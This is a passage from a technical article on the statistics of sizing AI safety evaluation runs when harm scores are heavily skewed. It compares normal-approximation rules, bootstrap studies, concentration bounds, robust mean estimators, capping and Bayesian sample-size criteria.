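where $\chi^2_{0.90,\,n-1}$ is the value that such a variable stays below 90% of the time. If the basic formula gives 100 samples, this one gives about 118. (Bayesian evaluators use assurance too, with a prior in place of a fixed $\sigma$.)

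The example score needs a much larger increase in sample size. At 5,126 samples, the standard error of $s^2$ is 47% of the true variance. Treating the distribution of $s^2$ as normal gives about 7,600 samples for 90% assurance, but this is rough because the variance estimates are very skewed.

When scores are skewed, runs that miss the rare extreme scores tend to produce narrow intervals, so they count as successes if a sample size is judged only by how likely it is to give a narrow enough interval. The evaluator therefore also has to check how often the interval contains the true value.

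### Cochran's rule

The survey statistician William Cochran proposed a minimum sample size for trusting the normal approximation with positively skewed data. As Kott and Levine (2024) state it in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, the ordinary 95% interval for a mean is reasonable when

$$n > 25\,\gamma_1^2,$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the skewness. They call the rule crude. Cochran designed it to keep a nominal 95% interval from missing the true mean more than 6% of the time.

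The example score has a skewness of 20.2, so Cochran's rule gives about 10,200 samples, twice the number from the margin-of-error formula. The two requirements are equal at a relative margin of about 14%. A run sized for a tighter margin already satisfies Cochran's rule, but an evaluator who would accept a looser one still needs about 10,200 samples for the stated 95% confidence level to be reliable.

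Later work put the rule on a firmer footing. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derived it from an Edgeworth expansion, which adds correction terms to the normal curve based on the skewness and kurtosis of the scores. They also extended it to runs that estimate their own SD. Hoglund (1991), in *Bounds for the sample size to justify normal approximation*, had already worked out the correction for that case. To a first approximation, a nominal 95% interval misses the true mean with probability

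$$0.05 + \frac{0.28 + 0.25\,\gamma_1^2 - 0.016\,\gamma_2}{n},$$

where $\gamma_2$ is the kurtosis minus 3. Allowing one percentage point of extra error gives $n > 28 + 25\gamma_1^2 - 1.6\gamma_2$, which is Cochran's rule with two adjustments. The high kurtosis of the example score lowers the minimum to about 8,400.

This minimum controls the total error and hides how lopsided the error is. Skewness makes one kind of miss more common and the other rarer by nearly equal amounts, which cancel in the total. If each kind of miss has to be within half a percentage point of its nominal 2.5%, Hoglund's bound becomes $286\,\gamma_1^2$, or about 117,000 samples for the example score. Applying the expansion to four sample sizes gives these approximate figures:

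| Samples | Where the number comes from | Coverage | Interval entirely below the true mean | Interval entirely above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,126 | 20% margin of error | 93.4% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| 8,400 | Hoglund's bound on total error | 94.0% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 10,200 | Cochran's rule | 94.2% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 117,000 | Hoglund's bound on each side | 94.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Total coverage at 5,126 samples is decent, but when the interval misses, it is about six times as likely to understate the harm as to overstate it. Understating harm is the more dangerous mistake in a safety evaluation.

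When scores are skewed, a sample's average and SD move together. For large $n$, the correlation between $\bar{X}$ and $s^2$ is $\gamma_1/\sqrt{\text{kurtosis}-1}$, which is zero for symmetric scores and 0.60 for the example score. A run with too few extreme scores has a low average and a narrow interval, so the interval ends below the true mean. A run with too many extreme scores has a high average, but its interval is wide enough that it usually still includes the true mean.

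Cochran's rule compares the sample size with a multiple of the squared skewness, so it works only if the skewness is finite. For a power-law tail, that requires a tail shape $\xi$ below 1/3. For $\xi$ between 1/3 and 1/2, the variance is finite and the margin-of-error formula still gives a sample size, but Cochran's rule can't confirm that it is large enough.

Pass/fail scores also need fewer samples here. For outcomes that take evenly spaced values, Hoglund gives a bound on the total error of $34(h/s)^2$, where $h$ is the spacing and $s$ is the SD, which is either known in advance or fixed by the mean. If 5% of responses fail, this comes to about 720 samples. By the matching bound, measuring the severity of those failures on the example scale takes more than ten times as many.

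### Why a pilot misleads

Evaluators usually estimate $\sigma$ from a pilot, a small preliminary run. The sample variance $s^2$ is close to an average of the squared distances $(X-\mu)^2$, which each have mean $\sigma^2$ and variance $\sigma^4(\text{kurtosis}-1)$. The formula for the standard error of a mean therefore gives $s^2$ a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{(\text{kurtosis}-1)/n}$. For a pilot of 500 responses, this is 6% if the scores are normal and 150% for the example score.

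Most of these pilots underestimate the variance. In the 78% that contain none of the one-in-2,000 responses, the scores follow a distribution with a variance of 0.226, compared with the true 0.363. For a half-width of 0.0165, the formula then gives an average of about 3,200 samples instead of 5,126.

Checking Cochran's rule with the same pilot doesn't reveal that the sample size is too small. Without the one-in-2,000 responses, the skewness is about 10 and the rule gives a minimum of 2,500. A plan for 3,200 samples therefore appears large enough for the normal approximation, although the true minimum is 10,200.

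Some pilots instead greatly overestimate the variance. About one in 30 contains a response that scores 20 or more. A single score of 20 adds 0.8, more than twice the true variance, to the estimate and raises the planned run to about 14,400 samples.

A larger pilot is not a practical fix. Reducing the relative standard error of the variance estimate to 20% takes about 50 responses when scores are normal but about 28,000 for the example score, which is more than five times the size of the run the pilot is meant to plan.

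Hoglund suggests starting with a reasonably large sample, computing the bound from its estimated skewness and kurtosis, and enlarging the sample until its size exceeds the bound. This is sensible for moderately skewed data, but with extreme skewness it can stop too early, because the skewness computed from $n$ scores cannot exceed roughly $\sqrt{n}$. For example, the skewness computed from 400 scores cannot reach 20.2, even if one response scores far above all the others.

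### What the simulations found

Researchers have tested these intervals on data that resemble language-model evaluations. In each study, they generate many artificial runs from a distribution with a known mean, compute an interval from each run and count how many of the intervals contain that mean.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated pass/fail scores to test how often confidence intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. In small samples, intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval stayed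 close to the target.

They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to avoid assuming a normal curve. The analyst redraws $n$ scores with replacement from the run, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those averages. Even with 10,000 redraws per dataset, this interval contained the true average less than 95% of the time, much like the normal interval.

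Part of the explanation is that all the scores in a run can be the same. If all the answers are right, every redraw is identical and the interval has zero width. This can also happen with continuous harm scores that are mostly zero. A run of 50 responses on the example score contains only zeros 7.7% of the time, and then the normal and bootstrap intervals both run from zero to zero. More generally, no redraw can contain a score higher than the largest one in the run, so the bootstrap cannot make up for extreme scores that the run missed.

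Bowyer and colleagues recommend against using the central limit theorem with fewer than "a few hundred" datapoints. Their simulations with independent questions stop at 100, and they did not test continuous scores. They also spread the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, so only 5% of the simulated models have a rate below 5%, where many safety failure rates lie.

Arawjo (2026) simulated 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces the evalstats software package. Some distributions were strongly skewed, and in one, 70% of scores were exactly zero. Each combination of distribution and sample size had 2,000 runs. The methods included the t interval, which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger cut-off for small samples, and the BCa bootstrap, which shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness.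 The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals, and its last column gives the lowest coverage for any single combination.

| Interval | 15 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 37.4% |
| BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 93.4% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| t | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 37.6% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 88.8% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 37.7% |
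| Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |

The averages look tolerable from about 50 samples, but some individual cases are very poor. Of the methods in the table, only logit-t, which computes a t interval on the logit scale and converts it back, performed acceptably throughout. It needs a score with a known maximum. Arawjo notes that a finite set of unbounded scores can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but if the evaluator uses the largest observed score as the maximum, the interval will exclude the more extreme scores that the run has not yet sampled.

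The t interval did better on real data. Arawjo drew small samples from large sets of benchmark results and treated the average of each full set as the true mean. One of the continuous sets came from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should refuse. The interval contained the true mean 93.4% of the time with 15 samples and 96.6% with 100. These figures are weak evidence about harm scores because they are averages across several benchmarks, most of which measure text quality and don't have a large share of zeros.

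### Where the studies disagree about the bootstrap

Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 samples. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, a framework for running very large evaluations, reaches a more favourable conclusion and reports that BCa comes close to its target even in small samples. Mitra generated 1,000 datasets from a lognormal distribution with a log-scale SD of 0.5:

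| Samples | t | Percentile bootstrap | BCa bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| 200 | 92.4% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The BCa results at 50 samples are 94.3% and 93.4%. Mitra's figure, based on 1,000 datasets, has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the two studies barely conflict at that sample size. Their advice differs largely because Arawjo also considered smaller samples and worst cases across many distribution shapes, while Mitra tested one mild shape with no zeros.

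Results for the t interval are harder to reconcile. Arawjo found it about as good as the percentile bootstrap at 50 samples, but Mitra found it 2.5 points worse. For a lognormal with log-scale SD 0.5, Hoglund's expansion predicts coverage of about 93.7% at 50 samples. Mitra's 88.7% is five points lower, far more than sampling error would explain, so it deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

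Arawjo's study is inconsistent about the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each redrawn score. Arawjo writes that the method holds its nominal coverage on continuous data, but the detailed results show coverage of 88.8% at 15 samples and 92.7% at 30, reaching the nominal level only at around 50 to 80.

All of these simulations used scores much less skewed than the example score. The parameters of Arawjo's most skewed distribution imply a skewness of about 2.5, and Mitra's lognormal has 1.75. Cochran's rule gives minimums of about 160 and 77 samples for these shapes, so it is unsurprising that coverage recovers by a few hundred. The results support using the bootstrap or a t interval with a few hundred samples when scores are moderately skewed, but not when the skewness is 20.

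*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks by checking a random subset of items, calculated exact coverage for a sparse, bounded score by enumerating every possible sample from a population of 1,000 items. The ordinary normal interval contained the true value in 91.3% of samples with 50 audited items, 94.7% with 200 and 95.0% with 500. *CleanScore* therefore uses a distribution-free interval, which does not rely on the normal curve, as its main result whenever an audit has fewer than 200 items or fewer than 30 with a non-zero value. Counting non-zero values is a better safeguard than counting samples alone, but the threshold of 30 comes from bounded scores. A run of 600 responses on the example score would have 30 non-zero scores on average, enough to pass both tests, but Cochran's minimum is 17 times as large.

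Auditors also work with data that contain many zeros and a few large values, so their advice applies well here. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) recommends simulating the planned sample size under a range of plausible error rates before the audit starts. For a red-team run, this means choosing a distribution for the scores, generating a few thousand artificial runs of the planned size, and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain the distribution's mean and how many fall below it. The simulation takes little compute because it needs no model calls.

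The margin-of-error formula is only as accurate as the assumption about the tail. If the log-scale SD of the non-zero scores is 1.5 instead of 1, the formula gives about 18,100 samples for a 20% margin instead of 5,126, and Cochran's minimum rises from 10,200 to about 430,000. A pilot of 500 responses, with about 25 non-zero scores, provides little evidence for choosing between those two SDs.

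## Which frequentist guarantees hold without a normal approximation?

The margin-of-error formula is reliable only when a run is large enough given how its scores are distributed, and evaluators usually can't tell from a pilot whether it is. Some other intervals are proven to contain the true mean in at least 95% of runs at every sample size. They usually need more samples, and the proofs rely on assumptions about the scores that evaluators can't confirm from the run.

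### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose one model produces the example score, and a second behaves identically except that one response in a million scores 8.24 million. The second model's mean is about 8.3, roughly a hundred times the first's. Yet a run of 5,126 responses on the second model has a 99.5% chance of containing none of these rare responses, in which case its data look exactly like the first model's. A procedure that covers the second model's mean in 95% of runs must therefore include 8.3 in nearly 95% of its intervals for the first model. Increasing the rare score extends the argument to any larger mean, so the interval cannot have a useful upper end.

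*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) generalizes this to any family of distributions in which every mean is finite, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that if an interval contains the true mean with 95% probability for every member of the family, it also contains every other number with at least 95% probability. The theorem also covers procedures that collect samples one at a time and decide when to stop, so adaptive sampling does not get around it.

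Assuming a finite variance doesn't help, because the family of all distributions with finite variance meets the three conditions. So does the family of distributions whose moments are all finite, which includes that of the example score. By the central limit theorem, the normal interval's coverage approaches 95% for any one of these distributions as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

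A 2022 blog post, *You can't estimate the mean*, suggests ruling out very large values or very rare ones, or estimating the median. The median of the example score is zero, so it is uninformative, and a safety evaluator can hardly assume that rare harms don't exist. The remaining option is to limit how large the values can be, which requires a specific number, such as a maximum score or an upper bound on the variance.

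### A lower limit needs much less

If scores cannot be negative, the mean still has a guaranteed lower confidence limit, but not an upper one. Zhu and Duchi (2026) obtain this lower limit with few other assumptions in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*.

Their statistic is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each response, stakes a fraction $t$ of her money on the score being higher than $m$. After $n$ responses with scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ she has

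$$W(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - t + t\,\frac{x_i}{m}\right).$$

If the true mean is $m$ or less, the evaluator's expected wealth never exceeds $1, so she ends with $20 or more at most one time in 20. Reaching $20 is evidence, at the 5% level, that the mean is above $m$. The lower limit is the smallest $m$ at which she falls short of $20. Zhu and Duchi prove that this limit remains valid even if she picks the most profitable $t$ after seeing all the scores, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003.

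Suppose one response out of 1,000 causes $1,000 of damage and the others cause none. The average is $1, and the lower limit is about $0.019. This limit is weak, but it holds for any tail shape.

When scores are non-negative, an evaluator can therefore prove that a model's average harm is too high, but not that it is low enough. Zhu and Duchi mention certifying that average spending stays within a budget as a possible use, but such a test can only show that average spending exceeds it.

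### Scores with a known maximum

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the simplest guarantee for bounded scores. If independent scores lie between 0 and $B$, then

$$\Pr\left(|\bar X - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error rate $\delta$ gives

$$n = \frac{B^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a 0-to-1 score with a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's interval requires 3.689/0.005, or **738** samples, compared with 385 from the worst-case normal formula. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4. The worst-case normal formula assumes the same variance, so the difference comes from replacing the normal curve with an exponential bound that holds at every $n$.

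Hoeffding's formula assumes the largest possible variance, so it gives far more samples than necessary when harm is rare. In Zhou's pilot with Qwen, the mean toxicity was 0.003, and estimating it to within 20% would take 5.1 million samples by this formula.

Evaluators can also lose samples by applying the inequality carelessly. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, an unreviewed preprint, sizes a study in which a language model stands in for human participants. The study has four conditions, responses between 0 and 1, and a target of ±0.05 for the difference between two conditions. Yang's formula is

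$$n = \frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of conditions. It gives about 4,616 responses per condition, or 18,500 in total.

This is six times Hoeffding's 738 because Yang requires each average to be within 0.025 of its true value, which quadruples the sample size, and spreads the 5% error rate over all the conditions, which raises the logarithm from 3.69 to 5.77. Neither step is necessary for one comparison. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the difference between two averages, and then $n = \ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, or 1,476 responses per condition. Guaranteeing all six pairwise differences at once takes only 2,193 responses per condition.

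Such a guarantee covers only sampling error. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of answer comparisons, and lists problems the bound does not control, including label noise, data contamination and a mismatch between the test items and the intended population.

Empirical Bernstein intervals use the variance that the run observes instead of the worst case. In the version by Maurer and Pontil (2009), a 0-to-1 score satisfies

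$$|\bar X - \mu| \le \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(4/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term resembles the usual margin of error. The second covers the possibility that the run has missed rare high scores and shrinks faster, like $1/n$.

The table gives the number of samples required at 95% confidence for a target margin of 0.005, when toxicity scores have a mean of 0.02 and an SD of 0.05. It assumes that the run's sample SD equals the true SD.

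| Method | What the guarantee requires | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | no guarantee | 385 |
| Bernstein | known maximum and known variance | 1,230 |
| Empirical Bernstein | known maximum | 3,890 |
| Hoeffding | known maximum | 73,800 |

Using the observed variance cuts Hoeffding's sample size by a factor of 19. More than half of the empirical Bernstein margin comes from the second term, so much of the remaining sample size guards against scores that didn't appear in the run. If half the scores are 0 and half are 1, the widest possible spread, empirical Bernstein needs about 1,250 samples for a margin of 0.05, more than Hoeffding's 738.

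*STaR-Bets* (2025) attributes the looseness of empirical Bernstein intervals in small samples to their simple formula, which betting intervals do not use. Because a bounded score $x$ never exceeds 1, $1-x$ is also non-negative, so the gambler can bet on it too. Subtracting the lower limit for the mean of $1-x$ from 1 gives an upper limit for the mean of $x$.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the general method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) and proved that its intervals are tighter than Hoeffding's. The size of each bet depends only on the earlier scores. *STaR-Bets* instead designs the bets for a fixed sample size. It argues that the usual target, doing nearly as well as the best constant bet, is wrong for a finite run.

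Betting also gives a usable interval when every score in a run is zero, where the normal and bootstrap intervals have zero width. With $n$ zeros, the gambler's best strategy gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.058 for $n = 50$.

For scores with another maximum, the limit scales in proportion to that maximum. If the largest possible theft in a benchmark for hacking agents is $120 million, then after 1,000 attempts that steal nothing, the guaranteed upper limit on the average theft is still about $359,000 per attempt. The guarantee is correct, but the limit is this high almost entirely because of the maximum.

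Gaffke's interval is another option for bounded scores. To get the upper limit, the analyst adds one imaginary score at the maximum possible value, gives all $n+1$ scores random weights that sum to 1, and computes the weighted average. The limit is a high percentile of the averages from thousands of repetitions. The lower limit uses an imaginary score at the minimum possible value and a low percentile. The method resembles a bootstrap, but adds the imaginary score to account for extreme responses that the run missed.

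*Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) proves that the interval approaches the normal one in large samples. In the paper's experiments, it was also shorter than the other intervals compared, often much shorter when the variance was small. "Inadmissible" means that a better version of the underlying test exists, although the paper does not give a generally useful way to turn it into a shorter interval. Gaffke's interval is probably the best one to report for a bounded safety score, and an evaluator can choose $n$ by simulating the interval on plausible scores.

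### Scores with a known bound on the variance

A score with no maximum needs an upper bound on $\sigma^2$ instead. Suppose for now that the evaluator knows the true variance of the example score, 0.363. For a 20% margin, $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 53.4/0.04, or about 1,334. Each method below multiplies this by a constant that depends on the confidence level.

**Chebyshev's inequality** applies to the ordinary average:

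$$\Pr(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives $n = 20 \times 1{,}334$, or about **26,700** samples. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that this is essentially the best possible guarantee for the average if the evaluator knows only the variance. To do better, the evaluator has to use a different estimator.

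**Median of means** splits the run into $k$ equal blocks at random, averages each block and reports the median of those averages. One enormous score can ruin only the block that contains it. The proof has two steps. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block of $m$ responses has an average within $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ of the mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the blocks are, and by Hoeffding's inequality this happens with probability at most $e^{-k/8}$. With $k = 8\ln(1/\delta)$ blocks, the margin is

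$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 95% confidence this means 24 blocks and 32 × 3.00 × 1,334, or about **127,900** samples.

The argument is valuable because its sample size grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, as it does for normal scores, while the sample size from Chebyshev's inequality grows with $1/\delta$. The constant of 32 is larger than necessary because both steps are loose. Computing the exact binomial probability in the second step and using five blocks reduces the requirement to about 35,200 samples, which is still more than Chebyshev's inequality requires at 95% confidence.

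The typical error of the median-of-means estimate is much smaller than the guaranteed bound. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result that, with many large blocks, its variance is $\pi/2$ times that of the average, so matching the average's precision takes only about 57% more samples.

Block averages of harm scores are skewed upwards, so their median lies below the true mean. If an evaluator splits 5,126 responses on the example score into 24 blocks, the median block average is about 11% too low.

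**Catoni's estimator** reduces the influence of extreme scores without splitting the run. The ordinary average is the value $y$ that solves $\sum(X_i-y)=0$. Catoni instead solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(\alpha(X_i-y)\big)=0,\qquad \psi(x)=\ln\left(1+x+\frac{x^2}{2}\right)\text{ for } x\ge 0,$$

with $\psi(-x)=-\psi(x)$. Small deviations pass through almost unchanged, while large ones grow only logarithmically. The parameter $\alpha$ depends on $n$, the variance and the confidence level. For the example score at the sample size derived below, a score of 20 counts as roughly 18.5, a score of 100 as 61, and a score of 1,000 as 154. If each side may fail with probability $\delta/2$, the margin is

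$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-2\ln(2/\delta)}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives 2 × 3.689 × (1,334 + 1), or about **9,850** samples.

| Method | Multiplier of σ²/ε² | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula, no guarantee | $z^2$ | 5,126 | 8,850 | 14,400 |
| Catoni | about $2\ln(2/\delta)$ | 9,850 | 14,100 | 20,300 |
| Chebyshev | $1/\delta$ | 26,700 | 133,400 | 1,334,000 |
| Median of means | $32\ln(1/\delta)$ | 127,900 | 196,600 | 294,900 |

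Median of means needs fewer samples than Chebyshev only above about 99.4% confidence. Catoni's estimator leaves little room for improvement. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2026) derives an estimator whose failure probability, for a fixed margin, falls at the fastest possible exponential rate as the sample grows. Its formula gives 9,847 samples for the example score, about four fewer than Catoni's. No method can guarantee the margin with fewer than about 5,126 samples, because normal scores with the same variance need that many.

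Both median of means and Catoni's estimator depend on the confidence level, so an evaluator who wants both a 95% and a 99% interval from the same run gets two different estimates of the mean. It is best to choose the level before seeing the scores.

### When the variance bound is wrong

Catoni's guarantee still holds if the evaluator uses an upper bound $v$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The required sample size is proportional to $v$, so a bound twice as large as $\sigma^2$ requires twice as many samples.

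A variance bound that is too low is more serious. A typical pilot of 500 responses suggests a variance of 0.226 for the example score, and Catoni's formula then gives 6,140 samples. With the true variance, Lugosi and Mendelson's derivation guarantees a 95% margin of 26% of the mean for this run, instead of 20%, and only about 53% confidence in a 20% margin. Chebyshev's inequality is less sensitive to this error because its error rate rises in proportion to the variance, from 5% to 8%.

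Median of means can be computed without knowing the variance. So can an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which, according to Van Parys and Zwart, matches Catoni's constant of 2 in large samples at high confidence. But the margin of error for both estimators still contains $\sigma$, so an evaluator without a variance bound cannot say how precise the estimate is or how many samples the run needs.

The run's data can't provide a guaranteed upper bound on the variance because, as Chen notes, the theorem of Bahadur and Savage extends to it. The bound must come from knowledge about the system. For example, the amount of money an agent can reach limits both the score and its variance.

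Another option is to keep the ordinary average and bound the error of the normal approximation. The Berry–Esseen theorem states that, with a known variance, this error is at most $0.4748\,\rho/\sqrt n$ for any tail probability, where $\rho = E|X-\mu|^3/\sigma^3$. Yang treats an error below 0.1 as small enough for standard tests, though that is twice the usual 5% error rate. For the example score, $\rho$ is about 20.2, so the bound is 13 percentage points at 5,126 samples, and reducing it to one point takes about 920,000 samples. *Can we have it all?* (2025) uses bounds of this type to build intervals that are valid at every $n$ and approach the nominal coverage as $n$ grows, but these intervals also require restrictions on the moments of the scores.

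### When the variance is infinite

If the probability of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-p}$ with $p$ between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance does not. Lugosi and Mendelson give a guarantee for median of means that needs only a finite moment of order $1+a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The margin shrinks like

$$\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{a/(1+a)},$$

and no estimator can achieve a better rate. For a tail exponent of 1.5, moments are finite up to just below order 1.5, so $a$ is essentially 1/2 and the margin shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. Halving it takes 2³ = 8 times as many samples. In general the factor is $2^{p/(p-1)}$, which is about 5 for an exponent of 1.75 and 64 for 1.2.

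The ordinary average's margin of error shrinks with $n$ at the same rate as that of median of means, but it widens much faster as the evaluator demands more confidence. With tails this heavy, a large error usually comes from one enormous score. The chance that some score exceeds $n\varepsilon$, which is enough to shift the average by about $\varepsilon$, is roughly proportional to $n(n\varepsilon)^{-1.5}$. Reducing the error rate tenfold, for example by going from 95% to 99.5% confidence, therefore makes the margin about 4.6 times as wide. The same change widens the median-of-means margin by only about 21%.

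These guarantees are more useful for understanding the problem than for choosing $n$. For a moment of order 1.5, the published constants for median of means give a sample size about 5,000 times the lower limit that Lugosi and Mendelson prove for any estimator. Van Parys and Zwart establish the sharp constant for another group of estimators at high confidence, but those estimators require the order of the moment and a bound on its size, and an evaluator who suspects infinite variance rarely knows either.

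### Trimming and capping the scores

A simpler way to handle extreme scores is to trim them, which removes the highest scores, or cap them, which replaces every score above a limit $c$ with $c$. Both narrow the interval, but mostly by changing the estimand. The table shows the effect of capping on the example score. The last column uses the normal formula with the same half-width as before, 0.0165.

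| Cap | Mean of capped scores | Shortfall from true mean | Variance | Samples for ±0.0165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0824 | – | 0.363 | 5,126 |
| 10 | 0.0798 | 3% | 0.276 | 3,890 |
| 3 | 0.0649 | 21% | 0.125 | 1,760 |
| 1 | 0.0381 | 54% | 0.032 | 450 |

With a cap of 3, the shortfall is larger than the interval's half-width. As the run grows, the interval narrows around 0.0649 and almost never contains the true mean. Trimming can be worse, since removing the top 5% of responses leaves almost nothing but zeros.

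Some versions still estimate the true mean. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse one that sets the cut-offs from half the data, moves any score in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off back to that cut-off, and averages that half. At 95% confidence, the upper cut-off is about the 27th-highest score in the first half, whatever the sample size, so the share of scores affected shrinks as the run grows. But the proof's constants are very loose, and they give about 1.1 million samples for the example score.

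A fixed cap is defensible if the evaluator wants to show that a model is too harmful. Capping can only lower the mean of a non-negative score, so a guaranteed lower limit for the capped mean also holds for the true mean. An upper limit for the capped mean isn't guaranteed to hold for the true mean.

A cap can also be part of the evaluator's definition of harm. For instance, a company might treat every loss above $10 million as equally unacceptable. The estimand is then the capped mean, and the cap belongs in the plan before anyone sees the scores. The cap also makes the score bounded, so the empirical Bernstein interval applies. With a cap of 10 on the example score, that interval reaches ±0.0165 with about 19,300 samples and needs no variance bound.

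The report should then give the share of responses above the cap, with its own pass/fail interval, because

$$E[X] = E[\min(X,c)] + \Pr(X>c)\,E[X-c\mid X>c].$$

A run can measure the first term and the probability, but the last factor, the average amount by which scores exceed the cap, is hard to estimate because so few scores do. On the example score, a run of 5,000 responses would contain only about three above a cap of 10.

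An extreme score may also be a mistake by the scorer. Extreme scores are few enough that someone can read each response and check its score, which is better than trimming them all on the assumption that they are errors.

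## How do Bayesian precision criteria choose a sample size?

Most of the frequentist formulas need a value for the variance, or a bound on it, before the run begins. A Bayesian evaluator instead uses a probability distribution over possible variances, then looks for the smallest sample size that should give a narrow enough credible interval. Statisticians have proposed several rules for deciding when a sample size meets this goal. On the same problem, some rules require more than twice as many samples as others, and one can have no solution.

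### The data an evaluator expects

The length of an interval depends on the scores, and at the planning stage there are no scores. The Bayesian solution is the prior predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every data set the run could produce. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters (for normal scores, the mean and the SD) and $x$ for a data set of $n$ scores, it is

$$f(x) = \int f(x\mid\theta)\,f(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

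where $f(\theta)$ is the prior. To generate one imaginary run, the evaluator draws $\theta$ from the prior and then draws $n$ scores from the distribution with those parameters. Imaginary runs differ from each other partly through sampling luck and partly because the evaluator doesn't know what the tested model is like.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is either 2% or 8%, with equal probability. The average is 5%, and a model with a 5% failure rate has a 0.6% chance of no failures in 100 attempts. Under the prior predictive distribution, which averages over the two possible rates, the chance is 6.6%, almost all of it from the 2% case. An evaluator who plans with the average rate alone would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a run with no failures.

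The prior can come from older data. In *Bayesian approach for sample size determination*, Brus, Kempen and colleagues (2022) planned soil surveys in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh using zinc measurements from earlier rounds. A safety evaluation could similarly base its prior on scores from the model's previous version.

### Five rules for one interval

For each imaginary run $x$, let $L(x)$ be the length of the highest posterior density interval, which is the shortest interval that contains the mean score with 95% posterior probability. Let $l$ be the target length. Both lengths are full widths, twice the half-width.

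The **average length criterion** (ALC) keeps the probability at 95% and takes the smallest $n$ for which the intervals are short enough on average:

$$\int L(x)\,f(x)\,dx \le l.$$

The **average coverage criterion** (ACC) instead fixes the length. For each imaginary run, the analyst places an interval $I_l(x)$ of length $l$ where it captures the most posterior probability. The rule takes the smallest $n$ for which that probability averages at least 95%:

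$$\int \Pr\big(\mu \in I_l(x)\mid x\big)\,f(x)\,dx \ge 0.95.$$

"Coverage" in this name means posterior probability, not the frequentist coverage of an interval for one fixed true mean. The two are related on average, however, because the left-hand side also equals the share of imaginary runs whose interval contains the mean that generated them.

Both rules allow some runs to miss the target as long as others compensate. The **worst outcome criterion** (WOC) requires $L(x) \le l$ for every possible data set. The **modified worst outcome criterion** (MWOC) requires this only for a set of data sets with high prior predictive probability, such as 90% or 95%.

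As with the margin-of-error formula, a rule based on **assurance** takes the smallest $n$ that gives, say, a 90% chance of a short enough interval. The Bayesian version calculates that chance over the imaginary runs, which differ in $\sigma$:

$$A(n) = \Pr\big(L(x) \le l\big).$$

According to *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues, 2026), assurance began in clinical trials as an alternative to power. It averages the chance of success over a prior instead of assuming one true effect. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Wilson, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) applied it to interval width.

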